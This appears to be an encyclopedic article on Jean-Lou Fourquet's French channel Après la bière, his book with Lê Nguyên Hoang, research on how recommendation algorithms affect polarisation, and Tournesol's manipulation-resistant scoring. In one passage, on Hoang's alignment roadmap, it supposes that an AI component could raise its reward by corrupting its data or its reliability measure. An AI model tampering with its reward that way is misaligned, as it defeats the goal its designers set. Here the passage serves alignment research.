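# Après la bière: Jean-Lou Fourquet's French YouTube channel on algorithms and AI ethics

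## The channel, its author and the work with Lê Nguyên Hoang

Après la bière ("After the beer") is a French-language YouTube channel about recommendation algorithms, digital technology and the risks that artificial intelligence poses to society. Its creator, Jean-Lou Fourquet, is a trainer and video maker. He wrote *La dictature des algorithmes* ("The dictatorship of algorithms", 2024) with the mathematician and YouTuber Lê Nguyên Hoang. Fourquet also gives talks and workshops on the same subject in France and Luxembourg.

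A recommendation algorithm is software that chooses which videos, posts or images a platform shows to each user. In simplified form, it uses past behaviour to predict how the user would respond to each item, sorts the items by that prediction and displays the top few. It predicts engagement, which is measurable activity that platforms try to increase, such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares. In an invented example, a platform ranks videos by expected watch time, without considering whether the user would later be glad to have watched them. A user has a 30% chance of opening video A and would then watch four minutes of it, so A scores 1.2 minutes. The same user has a 10% chance of opening video B and would then watch ten minutes of it, so B scores 1.0 minutes and ranks below A.

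Malcorps, Claes and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic literacy and media practices among young people in Brussels*, describe these algorithms as aids to navigation that also play an undeniable part in access to information. The researcher David Chavalarias, in Droits & Libertés' *Reseaux sociaux utilisateurs sous influence* (2026), says that platforms select both what people see and who receives what they post. The selection of recipients matters a good deal to a YouTuber. In the abstract for a lecture, Conférences de Montréal en éthique de l'intelligence artificielle's *Recommendation Algorithms as a Fantastic Opportunity for Good* (2021), Hoang attributed 70% of YouTube views to algorithmic recommendations, but gave no source. If the figure is roughly right, anyone who criticises recommendation algorithms on YouTube probably depends on one to find an audience.

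Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want, and not a flawed measure of it. Watch time is such a measure. Google's *À propos du système de recommandation de YouTube* (2021) gives the aim of recommendations as connecting people with content that inspires, teaches and entertains them. Inspiration and learning are harder to count than minutes watched. A system that maximises minutes can drift away from that aim, and any damage would come from software doing exactly what its designers told it to do. People often discuss alignment with much more capable future systems in mind, but the recommendation algorithm is already in use.

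### Fourquet's talks and workshops

Fourquet led an interactive workshop on 15 January 2025 at La Gaîté Lyrique, a cultural venue in Paris. The workshop was about how large technology companies' algorithms shape everyday choices and people's perception of reality, according to Outgoing's *Comment les algorithmes des Big Tech façonnent nos existences*.

Supermiro's *The Attention War with Jean-Lou Fourquet* summarises the programme for a talk in Belval, Luxembourg, on 17 June 2026. According to the summary, people talk constantly about artificial intelligence but much less about its power to prescribe what they read and watch. Recommendation algorithms on addictive platforms select the information that reaches European citizens, and this "informational diet" shapes the decisions they make for themselves and their countries. The companies in control are American or Chinese, and their leaders,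 on this account, show little interest in ecological limits or democratic processes. The talk then covers tools that help people find better information and decide in the public interest.

These two complaints need different kinds of support. The claim that the informational diet changes what citizens decide is empirical, and it could turn out to be true only in part or only for some people. The objection to foreign companies controlling access to information is about legitimacy. It would keep some force even if the measured effects on opinion were small, because a society might reasonably not want a handful of firms to have that power, however they use it.

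Another of Fourquet's 2026 talks, Luxembourg City's *Enseigner en 2026*, is about teaching and concentration. Its premise is that the "attention war" weakens people's ability to concentrate and encourages apathy, especially in the young, whose brains are still developing. The announcement claims that studies agree on this but names none, so it is better evidence of the talk's subject than of the harm itself. The proposed response is to teach in ways that revive the taste for learning and help pupils get used to the frustration of intellectual effort. It also has a moral side, setting solidarity, sobriety and slowness against immediacy and individualism.

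A teacher can try this remedy without any platform's cooperation, but it doesn't change the algorithms, so pupils go back to the same feeds after class. The Belval programme, which emphasises tools for finding information, is closer to Hoang's technical work.

### Hoang and the joint book

Hoang took an engineering degree at the École Polytechnique near Paris and a doctorate at Polytechnique Montréal. Postdoctoral research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed, then a job at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. The 2021 biography from the Conférences de Montréal en éthique de l'intelligence artificielle describes the EPFL job as leading e-learning and science communication projects, whereas Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang* describes the work at MIT and EPFL as AI security.

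Hoang's YouTube channel, Science4All, had nearly 200,000 subscribers in February 2021. An undated profile by the podcast Le Futurologue gives 240,000 subscribers and 19 million views. The channel's videos run 20 to 40 minutes and cover the mathematics of recommendation, AI ethics and the manipulation of information. *Science4All*, a guide from the Dutch research organisation Waag, rates the channel as more technically ambitious than most French-language material on AI and advises viewers to have some confidence in mathematics. According to the guide, the channel's main lesson is that a recommendation algorithm optimises a quantity that somebody chose.

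Hoang co-founded and presides over the association behind Tournesol, a non-profit platform that recommends YouTube videos based on its contributors' judgments. The podcast Le Futurologue also lists him as co-founder and chief executive of Calicarpa, a company that offers training and advice on the security of machine-learning systems, and as a member of the data and AI ethics committee of the telecoms company Orange. In an interview with the podcast, he discussed why recommendation algorithms deserve so much attention compared with a hypothetical superintelligence, and whether to pause AI development.

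Hoang's interest in the subject predates his book with Fourquet. In 2019 Hoang and the researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi published *Le fabuleux chantier* ("The fabulous construction site"), on making AI robustly beneficial, by which they mean that it does good even when data are faulty, people disagree and some try to manipulate it. In the Montréal lecture of February 2021, Hoang acknowledged worries about misinformation, polarisation and addiction, among others, but argued that the same algorithms could do a great deal of good by promoting reliable information and therapeutic content. According to the abstract, major philosophical, social and technological challenges remained.

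The French publisher Tallandier released *La dictature des algorithmes*, by Hoang and Fourquet, as a 368-page paperback on 21 March 2024. Its title is much darker than that of the 2021 lecture, and Tallandier describes its subject as the civilisational issue of the century. But Tallandier ends the description with a route towards more democratic algorithms and insists that there is still time to take back control. The change from "fantastic opportunity" to "dictatorship" is therefore probably a change in emphasis more than in conviction.

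The organisers of both 2026 talks in Luxembourg introduce Fourquet as the book's co-author. They summarise it in almost the same terms, saying that recommendation algorithms favour divisive and sensational content and that people could build systems that serve the common good.

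## The case against recommendation algorithms, and the evidence for it

Hoang and Fourquet base their case on how platforms make money. In Tallandier's summary, companies profit from attention, so they design their algorithms solely to capture as much of each user's time as possible, regardless of the consequences. Tallandier lists these as isolation, compulsive use of social media, worse mental health, mass online harassment, political polarisation, information warfare and calls to hatred. It also says that multinationals and authoritarian states control the algorithms, and that they have seriously weakened democracy and human rights.

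Hoang described the motive a little differently in an interview, saying that companies such as Instagram have no real business model beyond seeking as many users as possible, and that attention has replaced profit as the aim. Hoang included YouTubers in this. Hoang doesn't monetise Science4All, but a bigger audience brings contracts and makes it easier to publish a book. Paid subscriptions might remove the incentive if platforms wanted attention only to sell advertising, but probably wouldn't if they value attention for its own sake.

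The case against recommendation algorithms depends on two empirical claims. The first is that engagement-driven algorithms show people worse content than they would otherwise see, and the second is that seeing this content changes what people feel, believe or do. A study can confirm one claim without settling the other.

### How engagement ranking works

YouTube holds billions of videos, too many to score in detail for every viewer, so large recommendation systems usually work in stages. A quick search first narrows the catalogue to a manageable set of candidates. One method compares people with similar habits. In Google's example, a tennis fan may get jazz videos because other viewers of the same tennis videos also like jazz. A slower, more accurate model then scores and ranks the candidates.

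Suppose again that the score is expected watch time, now for two new invented videos. Video A has a 10% chance of a click and 12 minutes of viewing, so it scores 1.2. Video B has a 25% chance of a click and 8 minutes of viewing, so it scores 2.0. B ranks first because its more tempting title or thumbnail draws enough extra clicks to outweigh the shorter viewing time.

Now suppose that viewers later rate A 8 out of 10 and B 4 out of 10, and that the platform multiplies each score by the rating. A gets 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 and B gets 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.80, so A wins. But if viewers had given B 5 out of 10, B would have scored 1.0 and stayed ahead. Asking people whether they liked a video only helps if their ratings carry enough weight in the formula.

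### YouTube's reply

Google's statement of September 2021 describes a system that uses much more than clicks. The company noticed in 2011 that people often clicked on a video and then didn't watch it, so it added watch time to the ranking in 2012. Views immediately fell by 20%, which Google says it accepted in order to give users more value. It later added surveys in which viewers give a video one to five stars. Only videos with four or five stars count towards what the company calls valued watch time. Most people never answer a survey, so a model predicts the rating they would have given, and engineers check its predictions against real answers held back from training. The system also uses shares, likes and dislikes.

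A four-star threshold is stricter than the multiplication above. Video B's rating of 4 out of 10 equals two stars, so its minutes would add nothing to valued watch time. If Google's description is accurate, "single objective" is too strong a phrase for YouTube. But the statement doesn't include the weights, so an outsider can't tell how often a satisfying video ranks above one that is merely clickable.

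Even better satisfaction surveys would also miss a video's effects on other people, because viewers rate only what it did for them. Google concedes part of this, noting that somebody may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, it therefore uses human raters' judgments to train software that promotes authoritative videos and demotes "borderline" ones, which come close to breaking YouTube's rules. Google reported that after it began demoting borderline videos in 2019, US watch time on them from recommendations of channels people didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. It put viewing of borderline videos through its recommendations at well below 1%, and said it aims to keep such views under 0.5% of all views on YouTube.

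Google also disputes the economic argument. It says that borderline content is no more engaging than other content on average, that advertisers avoid it, and that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when YouTube demoted racy and tabloid videos. These figures come from the company, which also defines what counts as borderline. A fiercely partisan video that breaks no rule isn't borderline, so the figures are weak evidence about polarisation.

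### What the algorithms promote

*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026), which covers the 2022 presidential campaign, is the audit closest to a French YouTube viewer's experience. The researchers sent automated browsers to YouTube's French news section between 17 January and 10 April 2022. Each browser started with no viewing history, opened a random news video, watched for about five minutes and let autoplay choose the next four. More than 12,000 sessions produced 1.31 million recommendations. The researchers classified the 1,000 most recommended sources by hand. The rounded counts for the first and last steps are below.

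| Type of source | Recommendations at step 1 | Recommendations at step 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 96,000 | 74,000 | −23% |
| Radio | 63,000 | 50,000 | −21% |
| Online news | 27,000 | 18,000 | −33% |
| Print press | 24,000 | 8,000 | −67% |
| YouTube-native creators, including politicians | 51,000 | 65,000 | +27% |

Figeac and colleagues conclude that the system favors YouTube-native creators over established journalism even before it has any data on the viewer. The counts are better evidence of a drift toward native creators than of an initial preference for them. Established outlets had about four times as many recommendations as native creators at step 1, and still had more than twice as many at step 5.

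The recommendations for politicians are much more lopsided. Far-left politicians such as Jean-Luc Mélenchon received 444,116 recommendations and far-right ones 150,927, against 643 for the centre, 480 for the moderate left and 292 for the moderate right. The far-left total is hard to reconcile with the table, because native creators would have received only 325,000 recommendations even at 65,000 in each of the five steps. The exact ratios may therefore be inaccurate, but only an enormous error could eliminate gaps of hundreds to one.

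The audit can't show whether the algorithm favoured these politicians or whether they posted more videos, and more popular ones, than their rivals. The skew was there from the first step, and later steps sustained it without strengthening it much. That doesn't fit the popular image of a rabbit hole in which each recommendation is more extreme than the last.

Work by Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), which Figeac and colleagues cite, challenges the rabbit-hole theory more strongly. Audits of this type give several bots the same real person's viewing history. One bot then watches the videos that the person chose next, while the others follow recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that recommendations had a moderating effect and that personal preferences explained most partisan viewing. Both results could be true, since a newcomer to the news section may see a skewed selection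 while a committed partisan gets milder videos than they would have picked.

X, formerly Twitter, offers a cleaner comparison because its users can choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) captured the first 100 posts that participants would see in each. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and liberal ones only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological one.

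Ye, Luceri and Ferrara found a similar lean on X a year after the summer 2023 results. For *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), they ran 120 automated accounts during the 2024 US election, and right-leaning accounts gained the most exposure among users who didn't follow them.

There is good evidence that X's algorithm demoted news organisations and promoted activists, and suggestive evidence of something similar on YouTube in France. Platforms often change their systems, so these findings may not remain true. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that audits of that platform are hard to reproduce and their findings are short-lived.

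### Political hostility

Affective polarisation is dislike of people who support the opposing party. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether the order of posts affects this dislike. They recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 and installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including animosity towards the other party and support for political violence, and flagged those with at least four. After three days without changes, some participants spent a week with flagged posts pushed far down their feeds. Others got extra flagged posts, and control groups kept their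 normal order.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The confidence intervals only just exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first result), but the effects are in opposite directions, as the hypothesis predicts. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to roughly three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reports no detectable difference between supporters of the two parties.

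*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test. It assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 election. One ranking raised posts that showed qualities like curiosity and compassion, a second also lowered posts with insults and outrage, and a third inserted news from credible outlets. The fourth showed political posts that challenged stereotypes, and the fifth showed political posts that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value.

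On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the population by about one percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The team calls this a small change in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. It expects a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, since creators would adapt and the change would reach phones as well as desktop browsers. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it.

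These two experiments are strong evidence that ranking can affect hostility, but they don't show that engagement ranking caused it. It could have done so only if hostile posts earned extra engagement, and the evidence for that is mixed. Stray and colleagues cite several studies in which toxic, moralising or hostile content attracted more engagement, including a field experiment on toxic posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Based on their data, an engagement-based algorithm would boost hostile posts mainly because it boosts political posts in general.

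The alternative rankings also didn't clearly hurt the platforms' business. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If less divisive feeds reduce engagement so little, the profit motive explains too little of the polarisation to support Hoang and Fourquet's argument.

### Political opinions and information warfare

Gauthier and colleagues also tested the effects of X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have Republican priorities, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4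 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

However, neither affective polarisation nor party allegiance changed. Together with the reordering experiments, this suggests that reordering hostile posts can raise or lower hostility, but that X's actual algorithm in 2023 did not produce detectably more of it than a chronological feed.

Switching the algorithm off did not change users' political attitudes, probably because of the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues found that users who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts still appear in a chronological feed after the algorithm is turned off. This would also explain why a 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from turning the algorithm off. Another possible explanation is that the quarter of users who had chosen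 the chronological feed differ from the rest. The shift in attitudes after switching the algorithm on seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' attitudes hardly changed.

This is the best evidence here for Fourquet's worry about the power to prescribe what people read. It is also relevant to information warfare, because attitudes to the war in Ukraine became more favourable to the Kremlin by 0.12 standard deviations. But an algorithm that promotes American conservative activists could produce the same result without any involvement from Moscow, so the shift doesn't show that there was a foreign operation. Stray and colleagues also point to growing evidence that most users rarely encounter misleading or untrustworthy content.

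In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, however, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they built a video site that imitated YouTube and manipulated its suggestions to create filter bubbles and rabbit holes.

Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and few people who worry about YouTube think that is long enough to radicalise someone. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) also warn, in an earlier version of the study titled *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, that academic experiments can only detect effects above a certain size. The result is strong evidence against rapid radicalisation,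 but only weak evidence about the effects of years of viewing.

### Filter bubbles among young people

A filter bubble is the narrow range of information that a user supposedly sees when an algorithm keeps serving more of what they already like. *Quand les jeunes instrumentalisent les algorithmes des réseaux sociaux* (Stassart, 2023) describes a four-year research project at UCLouvain and Université Saint-Louis in Brussels on young people and recommendation algorithms. In interviews and focus groups with Brussels residents aged 15 to 25, most participants knew that algorithms filtered their feeds, even if they had only a rough idea of how.

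Many users had worked out ways to steer the algorithms. Some kept several accounts or regularly unsubscribed from channels. Others liked, commented on or replayed videos to get more of the same. Thibault Philippette, one of the project's leaders, concluded that filter bubbles exist to a lesser degree than the theory implies.

The finding counts against the idea that young users are passive and trapped by software, though it relies on what people said in interviews, which can't measure how varied their feeds are. In a second part of the project, the team built a news site with adjustable recommendations and asked 23 master's students in communication to visit it daily for a month. The students hardly touched the controls, and nearly all said they didn't feel competent to use them, even though their degree had taught them about recommendation algorithms. Young people may be good at working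 around a familiar feed and still have little control over it.

### Compulsive use, mental health and harassment

There is reasonably good evidence that algorithms capture attention. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching to X's algorithmic feed raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, and 82% of those who switched used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who kept the chronological feed. The claim that algorithms cause compulsive use is stronger, because it means that people keep scrolling when they would rather stop. A measure of engagement can't distinguish that from enjoyment.

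The evidence on mental health is weaker than the book's list suggests. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, and the alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested didn't improve it. In the Piccardi experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, on a 100-point scale, while they were using X. The difference had disappeared by the post-experiment survey. All three studies recruited from survey panels in the United States, so they are weak evidence on Fourquet's concern about teenagers. They also compared one feed with another, so they don't show whether social media as a whole makes people unhappy.

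Mass harassment is even harder to study this way. A harassment campaign depends on what thousands of people see and then do to someone else, but a browser extension changes only what each participant sees. An experiment that randomises individual feeds could therefore fail to detect an algorithm that made such campaigns much more common. To measure that effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities at once and count the attacks.

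## The proposed alternatives: robustly beneficial AI and Tournesol

Hoang was working on a remedy for these harms years before writing the book with Fourquet. In *Le fabuleux chantier* (2019), Hoang and El Mhamdi call for AI that is robustly beneficial. A platform's algorithm that promotes excellent health videos is beneficial, but it is not robustly beneficial if somebody can push a miracle cure to the top by buying ten thousand fake accounts.

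EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI* reports that the two authors consider this urgent for algorithms already in use. El Mhamdi remarked that people worry about an AI nobody can switch off, when millions of people already can't switch off their phones. The comparison is loose, because a strong habit differs from a machine that resists its operators, but it shows that the authors want more attention on existing algorithms.

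They start with recommendation because of its reach. The book uses the same 70% figure for YouTube that Hoang later used in Montréal, an old figure that seems to go back to a 2018 publication. Attackers can also easily exploit weaknesses in recommendation algorithms to spread fake news. And the ethical questions can't wait for agreement, which the book describes with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "philosophy with a deadline". El Mhamdi complained that computer scientists leave these questions to ethicists, who hand them back as technical problems, while the algorithms go on making millions of choices a day.

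### The alignment roadmap

*A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2018; revised February 2020) divides the work into five jobs, each assigned to a component with a person's name.

| Component | Job | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Erin | Collect data about the world | Fake or hacked data, and privacy |
| Dave | Infer the likely state of the world | Biased samples and deliberate poisoning |
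| Charlie | Score how desirable that state is | People disagree, and their wants are often ill-considered |
| Bob | Turn the scores into rewards | Alice may tamper with the rewards |
| Alice | Choose actions that earn the most reward | Rare errors, repeated at enormous scale |

Suppose the system recommends videos about vaccination. Erin collects viewing data and vaccination records, and Dave estimates whether a popular video has put people off vaccines. If it has, Charlie gives a lower score to the world with less vaccination, Bob lowers the reward, and Alice recommends something else. A system that only maximises watch time goes almost straight from Erin's data to Alice's reward, because it has no Dave to estimate what the video did to people and no Charlie to judge whether that was good.

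Even a well-designed Alice would make mistakes. Hoang points out that an algorithm that is right 99.9999% of the time is still wrong once in a million decisions. Large recommendation systems make billions of decisions a day, so at that accuracy they would make thousands of errors daily.

Bob's job looks the hardest to specify methodically. Alice could get more reward by corrupting the vaccination records than by improving vaccination. Hoang suggests giving larger rewards when Erin's data are more reliable and Dave is less uncertain, but admits it's unclear how to do this well. Bob would need some measure of reliability, and Alice would then have a reason to manipulate it too.

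Charlie's job raises a philosophical problem because Hoang wants the system to serve "volitions", meaning what people would prefer to prefer. He gives the example of someone who watches a cat video but would rather be the sort of person who chooses mathematics. The system might even have to predict the judgments of a better-informed version of that person. Hoang accepts that people may find some of those judgments repellent. If they do, their objection can't show whether the algorithm made a mistake or correctly predicted what they would think if they knew more, which makes it hard to hold such a system to account.

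The book and the roadmap belong to the same programme. Both begin with YouTube, and both recommend spreading the work over many machines so that one failure or hack can't corrupt the result. In *The fabulous endeavor* (Hoang, 2020), a talk named after the book, Hoang promised a roadmap of "more tractable subproblems", a phrase that also appears in the paper. But EPFL's account of the book mentions neither the five components nor reward tampering, so the two match more clearly in their aims than in their technical detail.

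### From a comparison to a score

Tournesol, French for "sunflower", does parts of Erin's and Charlie's jobs for the narrow question of which YouTube videos deserve a wider audience. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) start from the principle that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, so they set out to build a large, secure database of human judgments.

A contributor chooses two videos and moves a slider towards the one they think platforms should recommend more widely. In YouTube's satisfaction surveys, by contrast, viewers report only what they themselves thought of a video. Contributors can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, including reliability, clarity, encouragement of better habits and entertainment. Visitors can decide how much each criterion counts in their own recommendations.

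Each judgment is a pairwise comparison. Hoang and colleagues preferred this to star ratings because people use rating scales differently. A mathematics video rated by very rigorous viewers may score lower on reliability than a less reliable video on another subject rated by undemanding viewers.

To turn comparisons into scores, Tournesol builds on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. For a simple two-way choice between video A, with score a, and video B, with score b, the model is:

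P(A preferred) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If A has a score of 1 and B a score of 0, the probability is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11 and 10 give the same probability. In practice, the software starts from the choices and searches for the scores that make them most probable.

Tournesol's slider has 21 positions, from −10 to 10, so a contributor can say that one video is slightly better or much better. The platform's first version put these graded answers into the two-way model, with an awkward result: a contributor who left the slider in the middle might as well not have answered. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, solved this by giving each possible grade its own probability. If r is the grade rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with positive values favouring A, and d is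 the score gap a − b, the probability of r is proportional to eʳᵈ. The average grade is then:

coth(d) − 1/d

A gap of 1 between two scores gives an average of 0.31, or about 3 on the slider, and a gap of 5 gives 0.80, or 8 on the slider. An answer in the middle now moves the two scores closer together.

Tournesol's version assumes that if two videos are equally good, every grade is equally likely. That's odd, because people would presumably answer "about the same" more often than "far better". Fageot and colleagues also describe a version that favours middle grades, so the general method doesn't depend on this assumption.

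The model also pulls every score towards zero. Without that pull, a single grade of 10 would imply an infinite gap between two videos. With Tournesol's settings, that grade alone gives them scores of about +5 and −5. The pull also limits how much a misclick can distort the scores. Fageot and colleagues proved that better grades for a video can never lower its score.

### From one person's scores to the group's

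Contributors use the slider differently. In 2021, one stayed close to the middle while another, le_science4all, gave much more extreme grades to similar videos. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that now puts contributors' scores on a common scale. The software uses up to 100 of the most active contributors who have enough trust as its reference, then stretches and shifts everyone else's scores to match theirs on the videos they have in common. For example, if Ana scores three videos 1, 2 and 3 and Ben scores them 2, 4 and 6, their scores differ only in the size of the units.

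The software also moves the zero point of the scores. Contributors mostly compare videos they think are good, so an average video on Tournesol is probably better than an average video on YouTube. The developers assume that only 15% of the rated videos are less worth recommending than a random YouTube video, so they set zero so that 15% of the scores fall below it.

The next step is to combine the scores, and an ordinary average would be a bad way to do it. Suppose four people give a video 6, 7, 7 and 8, and an attacker gives it −100. The mean falls from 7 to −14.4, but the median stays at 7. A score of −1,000 would lower the mean much further but not change the median.

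One vote can still move a median a lot when a video has very few votes. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a pull towards zero, which puts a fixed limit on how far one vote can move the result. Tournesol sets this limit at 0.1 on its internal scale, where most scores are between −1 and 1. If four fully trusted people give a video 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, the regularised median is only 0.4. A hostile fifth vote, however extreme, lowers it to 0.3. The drawback is that a good video needs about seven supporters to reach 0.7.

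Tournesol goes further by using the 20% quantile instead of the median. Roughly speaking, a video gets a high score only if about 80% of the voting weight puts it that high. This favours videos that almost everyone likes over videos that half the community loves and half hates. It also means that attackers would need about four-fifths of the votes to promote a bad video, but only a little over a fifth to bury a good one. This asymmetry is probably right for a recommender, since there are usually other good videos to show, but it would disadvantage a well-researched video about a subject that an organised minority dislikes.

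### Fake accounts

These measures don't help much if an attacker can open a thousand accounts, so Tournesol gives full trust to people with email addresses at domains where fake accounts are hard to create, such as the World Health Organization's. It gives no trust for an address from a public provider like Proton. Since this excludes most people, contributors can also vouch for each other. A fully trusted person who vouches for one newcomer passes on about 0.13 of a vote, and one who vouches for five people passes on 0.08 to each.

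Accounts without trust still get some voting weight, but their combined weight on a video can't exceed 2 votes plus 10% of the total trust of the people who compared it. If 30 fully trusted people and 1,000 fake accounts compare a video publicly, the fake accounts share 5 votes, or 0.005 each. The protection is much weaker for obscure videos. If only one trusted person has compared a video, a handful of fake accounts can have 2.1 votes in total, against that person's one.

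In simulations by Hoang and colleagues, strict limits on each user's influence helped when many users were untrustworthy, and looser limits gave more accurate scores when most were honest. These simulations can show that the software recovers scores the researchers already know, but not that Tournesol's top-rated videos make anyone better informed. The developers reported that several active users liked the new system, but said they hadn't collected feedback systematically.

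### Scale, contributors and dependence on YouTube

In September 2024, Tournesol had over 10,000 active users, who had made more than 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. On average, each user had made about 19 comparisons, and each video appeared in about 11. These averages make the data look better than they are, because a few contributors provided most of the ratings in the 2021 figures, and several of a video's comparisons may come from the same person.

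The browser extension, which shows Tournesol's recommendations on the YouTube home page, has a smaller audience. Mozilla's *Tournesol Extension* listed 1,707 Firefox users in May 2026, and ExtScope's *Tournesol Extension* reported roughly 3,000 Chrome users in June 2026. Together, these are fewer than 5,000 people, a respectable panel for a research project but a tiny audience for an alternative to YouTube's own recommendations.

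Part of the problem is that comparisons take effort. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting simple ratings as well. Its model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary video on the border between good and bad. In simulations with a fixed budget, a mixture of ratings and comparisons did better than either one alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items. This makes sense because a quick rating can separate a video denying climate change from one by a reliable expert, and a comparison can then decide between two good explainers.

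Another remedy is to estimate scores for videos that nobody has compared. Tournesol's basic model gives them zero, whatever they contain. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) develops a way to infer a score from similar videos while still guaranteeing that better grades can't lower a video's score. Something like this seems essential, because volunteers will never keep up with YouTube's uploads.

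Having more contributors wouldn't necessarily make them more representative. In 2021 Hoang and colleagues expected young, technology-savvy men to dominate. Trusted email domains probably add a bias towards people at universities and large institutions. The team planned to use demographic information to give more voting power to members of underrepresented groups, and to give experts more power on technical subjects. The voting formula in *Solidago* includes neither adjustment. Reweighting can also conflict with the rule that no account should count too much. If only five older women contribute, giving each the weight of a hundred people makes the result depend heavily on those five.

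The developers have partly answered the worry about dependence on YouTube. The public comparisons are free to download and reuse, the code is open source, and *Solidago* can score things other than videos. They also hope to eventually distribute the data and calculations across contributors' devices. But Tournesol's videos are on YouTube, and its extension works on YouTube's pages, so Google could make the extension useless by redesigning the site, even unintentionally.

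### Opening the platforms by law

Tournesol would need legislation to have a more secure place. Anne Alombert, a philosopher at Université Paris 8 and a member of France's digital council, the Conseil national du numérique, describes in detail one way to get the more democratic algorithms that Hoang and Fourquet want. Her note, *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives* (2024), appeared in the same month as their book. She argues that governments should limit the power of platforms before banning phones in public places or rationing people's data.

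Alombert wants citizens to take part in recommending content and cites Tournesol as evidence that this is possible. Newspapers, universities, political parties and groups of jazz musicians could each run a recommender with published criteria. Users could choose one or alternate between several, much as readers choose between the conservative *Le Figaro* and the communist-leaning *L'Humanité*.

For this to work on Facebook, TikTok or X, the law would have to force them to let outside services rank their content. Alombert calls this *dégroupage*, or unbundling, after the rules that made France Télécom open its copper telephone lines to competitors. Platforms might receive compensation, as telecoms companies did. Alombert concedes that newcomers could copy the engagement-driven model, and proposes financial penalties for business models that exploit attention, along with public support for non-profit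 recommenders.

Unbundling would directly address Fourquet's objection to a few foreign companies controlling access to information. Its effect on polarisation is much less certain. A political party might not design its recommender to maximise watch time, but it would design it to win votes, and committed supporters could choose a more partisan feed than the platform now gives them. Many other users might never choose a recommender; the Brussels students who had a month to adjust a news site's recommendations hardly touched the controls.

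The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, is more modest. It requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation algorithms, and the largest ones to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. It also gives approved researchers a way to get platform data, which could help settle some disputes about harm. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Act in February 2024.

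Alombert welcomes these powers but notes that European rules are still designed for centralised platforms. Users can refuse a profiled feed, but the same company supplies the alternative. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that the right to refuse may make little difference to people who have used the algorithm for years, because they keep following the accounts it led them to.

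In 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, encouraged video platforms to be more open about how their recommendation algorithms work. It wanted them to treat video makers fairly, since most makers can't negotiate their terms. More openness might help Fourquet understand why some videos reach more viewers than others, but it wouldn't let viewers replace YouTube's ranking with Tournesol's.

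## The channel's place in French-language communication about AI safety

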